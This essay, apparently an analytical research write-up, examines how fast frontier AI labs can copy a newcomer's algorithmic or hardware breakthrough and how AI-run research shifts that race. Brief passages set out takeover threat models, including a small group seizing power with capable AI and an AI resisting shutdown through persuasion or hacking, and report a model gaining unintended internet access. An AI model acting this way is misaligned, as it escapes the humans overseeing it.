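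### How quickly others have caught up

In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won a public contest by a wide margin. A small group at the University of Washington knew its general approach but not the details of the network or how DeepMind had trained it. Within about seven months the group had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on the contest's measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The group and DeepMind published their methods on the same day in July 2021. Epoch AI estimates that the group used about half as much compute as DeepMind, on 64 older chips.

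Competitors responded faster to OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, Google released one in December, and DeepSeek released the full R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic worked out how to build such models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, finding the method took only a small part of the five months before Anthropic released its own in February 2025.

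OpenAI's real lead was longer than these dates imply, because it had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. In November 2023 the press reported a secret OpenAI project called Q*, now widely regarded as a forerunner of o1. Nobody overtook OpenAI in the ten months between those reports and o1's release, perhaps because the rumours gave little idea of what the project could do.

Copying can also take much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on unusual machine learning problems and finds that more than a year passed before an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, matched GPT-4. Meta had to pay for an enormous training run, whereas DeepSeek could add reasoning to a model it already had.

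More recent estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones range from three to seven months. The newest comes from a study of how well models find and exploit security flaws, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists under 16 October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested models on this.

| What the estimate covers | When | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months |
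| General capability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Security skills, AISI | model of June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Security skills, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The table doesn't show that the lag is growing, since the rows cover different skills. On security, AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Public test scores may overstate the open models' ability, because their developers can train on similar questions. Release dates also leave out any time that a closed lab keeps a model to itself, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead over China.

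These delays are for followers that had less compute than the leader. A frontier lab copying a newcomer would have more compute than the newcomer, so it could run more experiments and would probably finish sooner. But the followers were copying language models, which they already knew how to build. Engineers might need longer to copy a newcomer's brain-like system if they had never worked on anything like it.

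### Noticing, working it out and retraining

The delay before a leader can match the newcomer has three parts:

lead = time to notice + time to work out the method + time to retrain

How quickly rivals notice a breakthrough depends mostly on whether there is a product. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies in the 1980s and found that rivals usually learned of a decision to develop a new product within 12 to 18 months, and knew in some detail how a new product worked within about a year. AI researchers change jobs often and gossip a lot, so a year is probably a long time to hide a major project in the same city as the leading labs.

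The cases above suggest that working out the method could take anywhere from two weeks to seven months. Retraining takes about three months in Epoch AI's illustration, but a leader with fifty times the newcomer's compute could repeat the newcomer's training run faster than that. It couldn't cut a ninety-day run to two days, because many training steps have to run one after another.

Putting these together gives some rough guesses for a leader that takes the newcomer seriously:

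| What the newcomer does | Noticing | Working out the method | Retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the method | none | under 1 month | 1–3 months | 1–4 months |
| Sells a product but hides the method | none | 1–6 months | 1–3 months | 2–9 months |
| Releases nothing | 6–18 months | 1–6 months | 1–3 months | 8–27 months |

A newcomer that releases nothing has the most time before imitators catch up, but it earns no money from customers. It could earn some while keeping its best work hidden by selling a weakened version of its model, or by releasing each model only after finishing the next one. It would have longer than any of these figures if the leaders dismissed it, as AltaVista's owners overlooked better search ranking.

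### Why imitators often earn more than inventors

In 1986 the economist David Teece tried to explain why companies often earn less from their inventions than their imitators do. One of his examples was the CT scanner, which produces X-ray images of slices of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at EMI, a British company better known for its records, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work. EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years, and had left the business two years after that. The scanners were complicated, so hospitals needed training, support and repairs, and General Electric already had the staff to provide them.

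Teece used the term "complementary assets" for whatever a company needs, besides the invention itself, to make money from it. If the invention is hard to copy, the inventor has time to build or buy these assets, but if it is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to whoever already owns the scarce ones. Teece's example of an invention that is easy to protect is the formula for Coca-Cola, and his example of one that is hard to protect is an algorithm, the simplex method for solving certain planning problems.

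In AI the most important complementary asset is chips. They are far less specialised than the service departments for medical equipment that EMI's competitors had spent years building. A frontier lab could therefore move its chips to a new method within weeks, while the newcomer was still trying to rent more.

Data would help the leaders less if the new method learned from something other than text. Their customers may also help them less than General Electric's did, because programmers can often switch software from one model to another with small changes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite its fame, but that two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Customers will probably try a newcomer's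 model once it is good enough for work they already pay for.

The newcomer would still find it hard to earn its way to equality before the leaders copied it. Suppose it won business equal to a tenth of that revenue and kept it for nine months. It would take in

$65 billion × 0.1 × 0.75 ≈ $4.9 billion

which is about a tenth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. So the newcomer would need investors, and they would have to believe that its lead would outlast the nine months. The leaders can raise money too. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News.

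Teece advises an inventor in this position to find a partner that owns the missing assets. OpenAI did this with Microsoft. A newcomer today could offer its method to a cloud company that has plenty of chips but no leading model, and together they might stay ahead longer than the newcomer could alone. But the partner would then have a strong claim on the profits and the method.

### When a short lead might be enough

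The leaders regain first place by copying the newcomer's original method only if the newcomer hasn't gone much further by then. It might have, if its AI could improve its own methods quickly. Let R be the leader's compute advantage, T the time before the leader can use the original method, and d the time in which the newcomer's further, unshared gains double its efficiency. The newcomer is still ahead at time T if

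2^(T / d) > R, which means d < T / log₂ R

For R = 50, log₂ R is about 5.6:

| Time before the leader has the method | Efficiency must double every | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 weeks | about 125,000 times |
| 9 months | 7 weeks | about 180 times |
| 18 months | 14 weeks | about 14 times |

Ho guesses that the whole field gains about a factor of 10 a year, so a newcomer with 18 months would have to improve only somewhat faster than that. A newcomer with four months would need unprecedented progress. Byrnes expects progress of roughly that kind, since he thinks getting from a promising paradigm to superintelligence could take anywhere from no time to two years.

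Even then, once the leader had copied the method, it would have its own self-improving system and fifty times the newcomer's compute to run it on. The leader would soon retake the lead if improvement depended mainly on the number of experiments, but the newcomer could keep or extend its lead if improvement depended mainly on how capable the system already was.

The newcomer might also use a short lead to stop anyone else from catching up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". He argues that whether one project gets it depends on how its lead compares with the length of the transition to superintelligence. If the transition takes days, the project in front will probably finish before the next one starts. If it takes many years, several projects will probably go through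 it together, and none will be far enough ahead.

In 2025 Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought argued that a small group with sole access to very capable AI could use it to seize power. Coups have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI could do much of their work. This scenario fits a government or a frontier lab better than a start-up with rented servers. Even an AI that was brilliant at strategy would need weapons or robots to hold a country, and until it had them the authorities could switch off the power. It could try to get around this by persuading people or breaking into computer systems.

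A company may find it easier than expected to hide a breakthrough during the transition. AI workers can't resign, and the company can read everything they write and erase what they remember. A few scientists directing thousands of them could replace hundreds of people who might leak the secret. A frontier lab could pay for the work by selling its older models, and its data centres would look no different from outside. The public has also heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that it might not believe an employee who raised the alarm.

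There are several objections to this. The developers may need ordinary customers to show them where the system fails. Foreign intelligence services watch the leading AI companies closely. Raising billions of dollars is much easier with a successful product than with a secret. A sudden gain large enough to start the process is also most likely to come from one of the largest labs. All of these objections seem stronger against a start-up than against a frontier lab, since a start-up has no older model to sell and its cloud provider would notice a sudden demand for chips. But most of them would not apply if Byrnes is right that ten H100s would be enough, because the developers would have no large data centre to hide and would need to raise little money.

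### Whether algorithms alone can keep a newcomer ahead

A newcomer can't keep a lead that rests on a single algorithm the leaders can copy, because they will adopt it and go back in front with a larger model. AlexNet's short lead fits this pattern. A newcomer could stay ahead by finding one secret improvement after another, but against a fiftyfold gap it would have to meet the rates in the table above for as long as the gap lasted. It is more likely to stay ahead as Google did in search, by turning a temporary lead into money, computers and data. Google had two or three years to do this, while a newcomer selling a visibly better model today would probably have less than one.

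### Whether the pauses of 2026 give challengers time

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

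Anthropic's delay is longer, at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company has postponed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January. Smaller experiments have continued. The company has also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

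In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a fair point about OpenAI or Google, but six weeks is worth much less to a newcomer with a fiftieth of the compute. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in compute should be worth a lead of about 13 months. That implies that effective compute at the frontier grows by

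16^(12 / 13) ≈ 13 times a year

If a leader stood completely still for six weeks while a newcomer kept improving at this rate, the newcomer would gain a factor of

13^(6 / 52) ≈ 1.3

and a fiftyfold gap would shrink to about 37-fold. OpenAI's 11 days would be worth about 8%. A leader would have to stand still for around 18 months to lose a fiftyfold advantage. These figures exaggerate the effect of the real pauses, because neither company stopped all of its research.

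Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training begins, and that new products came out as usual in September and November. It also notes that Anthropic's October IPO prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there could have legal consequences. So there probably was a delay, whatever its exact length.

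Labs have also held back finished models. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. OpenAI has shelved a release as well. In both cases the lab still has the model, but its followers have nothing new to distil. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, instead of 6 or 7, if they couldn't follow them, and concludes that delayed releases might preserve or even widen the American lead. A newcomer with an original method would lose less than these followers, because it doesn't depend on the leaders' models.

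Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to build the next one. A newcomer the law didn't cover could gain those months with every generation of models. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than the American lead over China, Lifland thinks it would probably require an international agreement. If the leaders slowed down for that long and challengers didn't face the same limits, even a newcomer with no breakthrough could catch up.

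## Whether a new kind of chip could favour a newcomer

A leading lab can probably copy a new training method within months, but a new chip takes years to design and make. A newcomer with sole use of a much better chip could therefore stay ahead for longer than one with a better algorithm, though it would also need longer to get started.

### From a design to a working data centre

A new chip can't improve a lab's models until every step from design to installation works. Engineers first design the chip and test it in simulation. A factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, then prints it onto a silicon wafer. Other specialists mount the chip with its memory and connections, a step called packaging. Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make nearly all of it. Programmers have to write software that turns ordinary AI code into instructions for the new chip, and a data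 centre has to provide power, cooling and network links.

A new chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google. Companies seldom publish times for the separate stages, so these are rough figures:

| Stage | Usual time | What delays a small firm |
|---|---|---|
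| Design and simulation | 1–2 years | Hiring experienced engineers |
| First samples from the factory | 3–6 months | Waiting for factory time, and repeating the stage after a serious error |
| Memory and packaging | 1–3 months once supplies arrive | Large buyers reserve supplies far ahead |
| Software | 1 year or more, partly alongside the other stages | Few outside programmers know the chip |
| Installation | Weeks in a finished data centre, 1–3 years in a new one | Finding power and space |

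Google was unusually quick with its first tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip for neural networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the company designed, built and installed it in 15 months. The engineers made it plug into existing servers and left out features that would have delayed it. Google also already had data centres to house the chip and programs to run on it.

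Start-ups have taken longer. Cerebras, a Californian company, spent three years and nearly $200 million before its first chip worked in 2019, according to Huxiu's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026). Three students founded Etched in 2022. The company announced a working chip in June 2026, by which time it had raised $800 million and had more than 400 staff (Etched, 2026). It shipped its first rack of chips to a customer that July.

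Even Google faces shortages, but a small firm waits longest for factory time, memory and packaging because suppliers favour customers who order in bulk and pay in advance. Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?* reports the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI together want about 26 million TPUs in 2028 and 2029, about four fifths of the shipments he forecasts for those years.

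Chip start-ups have ways to shorten the wait. Etched took money from VentureTech Alliance, a fund with links to TSMC (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street*). Groq had Samsung make its latest chip. Groq and Cerebras also avoid the shortage of HBM by putting memory on the chip.

### Selling the chip or keeping it

A better chip that everyone can buy multiplies every lab's compute per dollar by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. In practice it may help the leaders more, because they can place the largest orders. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs and so competes with Google, says that Google has no public price for its Ironwood TPU and offers it first to large customers who negotiate a contract. A newcomer might have to wait a year for a chip its competitors were already using.

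A chip changes the order only if its owner keeps it, or if the leaders can't get it for some other reason. Suppose a newcomer has $1 billion to spend on compute and a leader has $50 billion, about what OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. Write h for the compute that each gets per dollar. With equally good algorithms, the newcomer is ahead when

h_N × $1 billion > h_L × $50 billion

h_N / h_L > 50

The newcomer's hardware must be more than 50 times better per dollar. A chip that is 10 times better would make its $1 billion worth $10 billion, which is still far behind. If the newcomer also had to spend $200 million developing the chip, as Cerebras did, it would have $800 million left and need a 62.5-fold hardware advantage. A secret algorithm with a tenfold gain would reduce the hardware advantage it needs to about sixfold.

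The chip also has to beat whatever the leaders can buy by the time it is ready. If ordinary chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, a design that is 50 times better than today's will be only

50 / 1.4³ ≈ 18 times better

than those on sale three years later. Nvidia's software improves too. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis tested DeepSeek's R1 on Nvidia's B300 and found that three software techniques raised each chip's output from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000. A start-up that compared its chip with a badly set up B300 could easily believe it had a tenfold advantage when it had none.

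Keeping such a chip private would also mean giving up a lot of money. If $1 billion worth of the newcomer's chips could do the work of $50 billion worth of Nvidia's, customers would pay almost $50 billion for them. The newcomer could use that money to buy far more compute, but the leading labs would then have the chip too.

A chip is much harder to copy than an algorithm. A rival that fully understood the new design would still need a year or more to make its own version. But the rival could try to buy the company behind the chip, and even $20 billion is small next to the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spending.

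### How GPUs took over AI

A computer's main processor, the CPU, can carry out almost any kind of instruction, but only a few at a time. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which a suitable chip can split into thousands of small calculations and do at once. A CPU doing this work spends much of its time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory. Hooker argues that researchers had most of the methods needed for deep learning by the end of the 1980s, but that unsuitable hardware held the field back for decades.

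Some companies and laboratories built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but the chips had too few customers to fund improvements. GPUs, however, had a large market in video games. A game has to calculate the colours of millions of pixels at once, which is similar to the calculations in a neural network. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to use its GPUs for other purposes.

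In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford reported that a GPU could train one kind of network up to 70 times faster than a CPU. Hooker writes that in 2013 researchers needed only two CPU cores and four GPUs for a task that had taken Google 16,000 CPU cores the year before, though the 2013 paper itself reports three machines with four GPUs each. Some of the early speedups looked big largely because the CPU programs were slow. When Intel's engineers carefully tuned 14 kinds of calculation for both chips in 2010, the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average. Intel sold CPUs and had an interest in this result, but few people had tuned the CPU programs before.

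GPUs thus gave some researchers a gain about as large as a newcomer would need today, for a few hundred dollars. They helped AlexNet win, but anyone could buy the same cards. The lasting advantage went to Nvidia, which already had annual sales of about $4 billion in 2012 and could fund new chips from its games business. Programmers then spent years writing AI software for Nvidia's CUDA platform, which made it harder to switch to another company's chips. Demand for Nvidia's AI processors still exceeds supply, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*.

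### What TPUs have done for Google

In 2013, Google decided to make its own chip after calculating that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. Jouppi and colleagues say the goal was to run neural networks ten times more cheaply than GPUs could. The chip's core is a grid of 65,536 small multipliers that work on 8-bit whole numbers. Multiplying these takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area needed for the 16-bit arithmetic that was common in neural networks.

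The first TPU ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times faster than the GPU and CPU it was using in 2015. This is the largest well-measured advantage that any AI company has had from private hardware, but it applied only to inference. Training needed more precise arithmetic, so Google kept buying GPUs for it. The advantage also didn't last long. In 2017 Nvidia said that a card it had launched in 2016 was about twice as fast as the TPU.

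Later TPUs can train models too, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on them. They are now modestly better value than Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* describes tests in which the Ironwood TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and 96% more than the B300, at the prices outside customers pay. At Google's own costs, it produced 77% and 130% more. With a private chip this good, a newcomer could get at most as much inference from $1 billion as $2.3 billion would buy on Nvidia's chips.

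On a budget as large as Google's, even a twofold gain is worth tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 25% of the world's AI compute, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, and that TPUs provide almost 4 million of these. Yet Google had been using TPUs for seven years when OpenAI took the lead with ChatGPT, which ran on Nvidia's chips. Google had been reluctant to release a chatbot, and its better hardware didn't make up for that.

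Google also shares its chips with its competitors. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's compute. The rest serves Google's other products or customers who rent it. Anthropic, Meta and Apple use TPUs, and OpenAI has ordered them. Bloomberg Intelligence expects TPU sales to grow from $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion in 2028, not counting what customers pay to use the chips through Google's cloud. Google had a better chance than any newcomer of keeping an AI chip to itself, but it preferred to sell it.

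Google's experience also shows how slow the software stage can be. Most AI researchers write their programs with PyTorch, a free set of tools. In October 2026, eleven years after the first TPU, Google publicly released TorchTPU, which lets existing PyTorch programs run on TPUs without changes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Expands AI Hardware Push With 2 New TPU Chips*.

### The hardware lottery

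A method's success may depend on which chips exist. Hooker says an idea has won the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Chip companies need a chip's intended use to last more than three years, so they design for methods that are already popular. Researchers then choose methods that run fast on those chips.

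Her main recent example is the capsule network, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 to help programs recognise objects from different angles. Two other Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, found in 2019 that its unusual calculations ran reasonably well on CPUs but extremely slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage roughly and then refines it, instead of writing it one piece at a time.

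Neither example shows that researchers lost a much better method. Capsule networks never clearly beat ordinary networks on large tasks, and it is hard to tell how much the hardware held them back. Text diffusion runs well on GPUs, which can work on many words at once, and Google demonstrated a diffusion model for text in 2025. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how a failed idea would have done on a different chip.

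Still, suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a method needs a hundredth of the calculations that a transformer does, but a GPU carries them out at 1% of its normal speed. Anyone who timed the method on a GPU would see no gain and would probably drop it. On a chip that suited it, the method would be a hundred times faster. A newcomer with $1 billion of such chips would match $100 billion of GPUs, twice the leader's budget. The leader would gain nothing from the method on its existing chips, so even if it learned the secret at once, it would need perhaps two years to design and make suitable ones.

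A brain-like method might run slowly on GPUs, because they handle scattered signals like the brain's poorly. But a newcomer would have to find the method, design a chip for it and raise the money for both. If the method ran only five times slower on GPUs, the leader could use the GPUs it already has despite the slowdown.

A newcomer could find out whether the method was promising without building the chip. It could run small tests on CPUs and count the calculations instead of timing them. It could also use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after they buy it, though Hooker calls programming FPGAs painful. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers design algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they can buy it. A convincing count could attract investors, but frontier labs can run the same tests, and some of them design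 their own chips.

### Chips for running models

Most chip start-ups now concentrate on inference. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so it often spends more time waiting than calculating. Cerebras and Groq keep the parameters in SRAM, which is memory on the chip itself. It is much faster than HBM but takes up a lot of silicon.

Cerebras makes one chip out of an entire wafer, with roughly 57 times the area of Nvidia's Blackwell. Huxiu puts its speed at up to 1,000 tokens a second, but it has only 44 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need

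1,000 / 44 ≈ 23 wafers

while four of Nvidia's newest Rubin GPUs, with 288 gigabytes each, could hold it. The connections between wafers are also slow, which wastes some of the speed when a model has to be split. Engineers can't easily add more memory, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking from one generation of chips to the next.

Customers will pay for speed, particularly when an AI agent needs hundreds of steps to finish a task. Cerebras's finance chief said in May 2026 that the company was sold out into 2027, according to Tech Times' *Cerebras Raises $5.55 Billion in AI Chip IPO* (2026). But fast answers aren't necessarily cheap, and these figures don't show how many tokens a customer gets per dollar.

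Cerebras, an independent, listed company, makes the best-known alternative to Nvidia's chips, but it is mainly helping one of the leading labs. OpenAI has agreed to pay it more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts of capacity by 2028 and has lent it $1 billion. OpenAI also has the right to buy up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares for almost nothing, which Huxiu says would give it about 12% of the company.

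In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire key staff. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia-Groq US$20 billion acquisition* (2026) describes the licence as non-exclusive. About 90% of Groq's employees were to move to Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems*. Some former engineers have since sued Groq's board, alleging that it kept billions of dollars from other shareholders. Groq now plans to use racks that Nvidia builds with Groq's technology, according to Downing's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (2026).

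Nvidia began full production of those racks in August 2026. Each holds 256 chips and can produce about 3,400 tokens a second in a benchmark that Nvidia cites, according to Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that Groq racks and Rubin GPUs together produce 35 times as much output per megawatt as Blackwell GPUs alone. The claim applies to very large models sold at a high price for fast answers, and it doesn't compare output per dollar. Even if it is accurate, it would not by itself favour a newcomer, because Nvidia will sell the racks to the leading labs.

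Etched's claims have the least public evidence. It promises much faster and cheaper inference, but its announcement gives no speeds or costs. In 2024 it described a chip that would run only transformers, while the system it now ships also runs Mamba, a rival architecture. Its first customer, the trading firm Jane Street, tested the hardware and then led a $700 million investment in the company, according to *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026). Jane Street's purchase is some evidence that the system works, although the firm also profits if Etched's value rises. Etched says it has more than $1 billion in contracts, and its customers include frontier AI companies.

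A better inference chip helps less with training, which has to store more data for each parameter, use more precise arithmetic and keep thousands of chips in constant communication. Cerebras designed its chip for training as well, but sold few while the industry was spending mostly on training. Inference chips can help with the part of training in which a model practises on set tasks, because the model has to generate many attempts. If generating those attempts made up half the cost of a training run, a chip that did it for free would only halve the total cost.

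### Analogue, optical and thermodynamic computing

Some researchers want to replace digital calculation with a physical process that gives the answer more directly. An analogue chip can store each of a network's parameters as the conductance G of a tiny component, meaning how easily current flows through it. If the inputs are voltages V, the current leaving a column of components is

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

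which is the sum that a neural network needs. The chip does the multiplication and addition where it stores the parameters, so it doesn't have to fetch them from memory. But small errors in the components and their readings add up.

In 2018 Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM trained small networks with analogue memory and got about the same accuracy as ordinary software. They estimated that a complete chip could be about a hundred times more energy-efficient than the GPUs of the time, but they hadn't built one. Their experiment used about 200,000 artificial synapses and did part of the work in software. In 2023 IBM built chips that each had 35 million memory components and used five of them to run a speech-recognition network that it had already trained elsewhere. They were nearly as accurate as the software version.

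Optical chips calculate with light. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported a processor that ran several standard neural networks, including a small language model, at 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts. At 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt, it was less efficient than the H100, an ordinary chip from 2022 that can reach about 1.4 trillion at similar precision. The demonstration was still important because earlier optical chips had mostly run much simpler tasks. *HEANA* (2024) proposes an analogue optical chip, also for inference.

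Thermodynamic computers use the random electrical noise in a circuit to produce random samples, which a digital chip has to calculate step by step. Extropic, an American start-up, estimated in 2025 that its design could generate tiny, simple images of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. The estimate came from a simulation of chips it hadn't yet built at that size. Nobody knows whether the approach would work for a large language model, which would probably need a different training method.

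A large saving in energy wouldn't reduce the total cost by nearly as much. If electricity makes up a tenth of what a data centre costs, a chip that used none would provide only about 1.1 times as much computing per dollar. The saving would be worth more to a lab that had money for chips but couldn't get enough power, but newcomers usually run short of money before they run short of power.

Hooker puts the lead time for hardware based on new materials at 10 to 20 years. Extropic's design uses ordinary transistors, so existing factories could make it much sooner, but a full-sized chip would still have to go through the same stages as any other.

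## Whether AI-run research will find the gains first

A group looking for a much better chip or algorithm now competes with AI systems as well as people. In AI-run research, AI systems propose, carry out or direct much of the work. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the leading labs can run more of the best models on their own research than their competitors can. This could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

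The argument against newcomers is that the leading labs have the best models in the world, including some they haven't released, and enough chips to run them as many thousands of agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little help). These agents can test ideas for saving compute faster than people can. So by the time an outside team of people finds a large gain, one of the labs will probably have found it already, and every gain the labs find leaves fewer for anyone else.

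This argument combines the prediction that AI will find the gains before people do with the prediction that the leaders will find them before newcomers do. Either could be true without the other. A start-up could rent AI agents that discover a new method before the leaders do, or scientists at Google could find it first with little help from AI.

### A race between leaders and newcomers

A simple model shows how much the difference matters. Suppose the leaders and the newcomers are looking for the same breakthrough, and each group is equally likely to find it at any moment. Write λ_L for the number of such discoveries the leaders would make per year on average, and λ_N for the newcomers' number. Then

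P(a newcomer is first) = λ_N / (λ_N + λ_L)

and the average wait until somebody finds it is 1 / (λ_N + λ_L) years. If both groups start at 0.1 a year, the results are:

| Whom AI speeds up | λ_N | λ_L | Average wait | Chance that a newcomer is first | Chance that a newcomer is first and succeeds within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 years | 50% | 32% |
| Leaders only, fivefold | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 years | 17% | 16% |
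| Both, fivefold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 year | 50% | 50% |

If AI speeds up only the leaders, the newcomers' chance of making the breakthrough first falls from 50% to 17%. If it speeds up both groups equally, that chance stays at 50%, but the breakthrough comes four years sooner on average. A newcomer is then more likely to make it within five years than without AI, because somebody almost certainly will by then.

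The starting point of 50% is arbitrary. In the earlier example with 100 newcomers and five leaders, the newcomers' chance was 89%, because only 5% of the leaders' experiments tested unfamiliar methods. If agents made the leaders' experiments five times as productive, the newcomers' chance would fall to 62%. Agents might also make the leaders more willing to try strange ideas, since no scientist would have to spend months on each one. If the leaders also raised the share of experiments testing unfamiliar methods to 20%, the newcomers' chance would fall further, to 29%.

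### How much research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed figures that labs could publish regularly. One is a rating of the company's research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI* (2026), Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share was under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but it isn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

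Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions two weaknesses in the index: labs have no standard method for such measurements, and Anthropic used AI to rate the work of AI. The index also doesn't show which tasks matter most, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work without leading any of the research that might produce a large gain.

OpenAI made a similar claim the same month. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still choose the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

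### Gains that AI has found

AI systems have done best at making existing programs faster. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

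Anthropic warns in a footnote that these numbers don't translate into savings on real training runs, because the numbers depend on how much the original code can be improved. Engineers have already carefully tuned the code for frontier training runs, so an agent is unlikely to make it 52 times faster. Comparing models with each other is more useful, because each one starts from the same code.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, has improved programs that Google uses. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the next round starts from the best ones. According to Google, AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. In mathematics,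 it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 in a method from 1969.

These are useful results, but each of them saves very little compute. To build a fiftyfold gain out of separate savings of 1%, a lab would need about

log 50 / log 1.01 ≈ 393

of them. It would need only about 21 improvements of 1.2x, the size that Amodei says frontier companies often find, or somewhat more if their effects overlapped.

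AI agents could keep a leading lab ahead without discovering any breakthrough. If they find dozens of small improvements and the lab keeps them secret, a newcomer's method has to outperform all of them combined.

Agents have also done one open-ended project from start to finish. Anthropic asked them how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing only as well as the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant doing as well as the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute.

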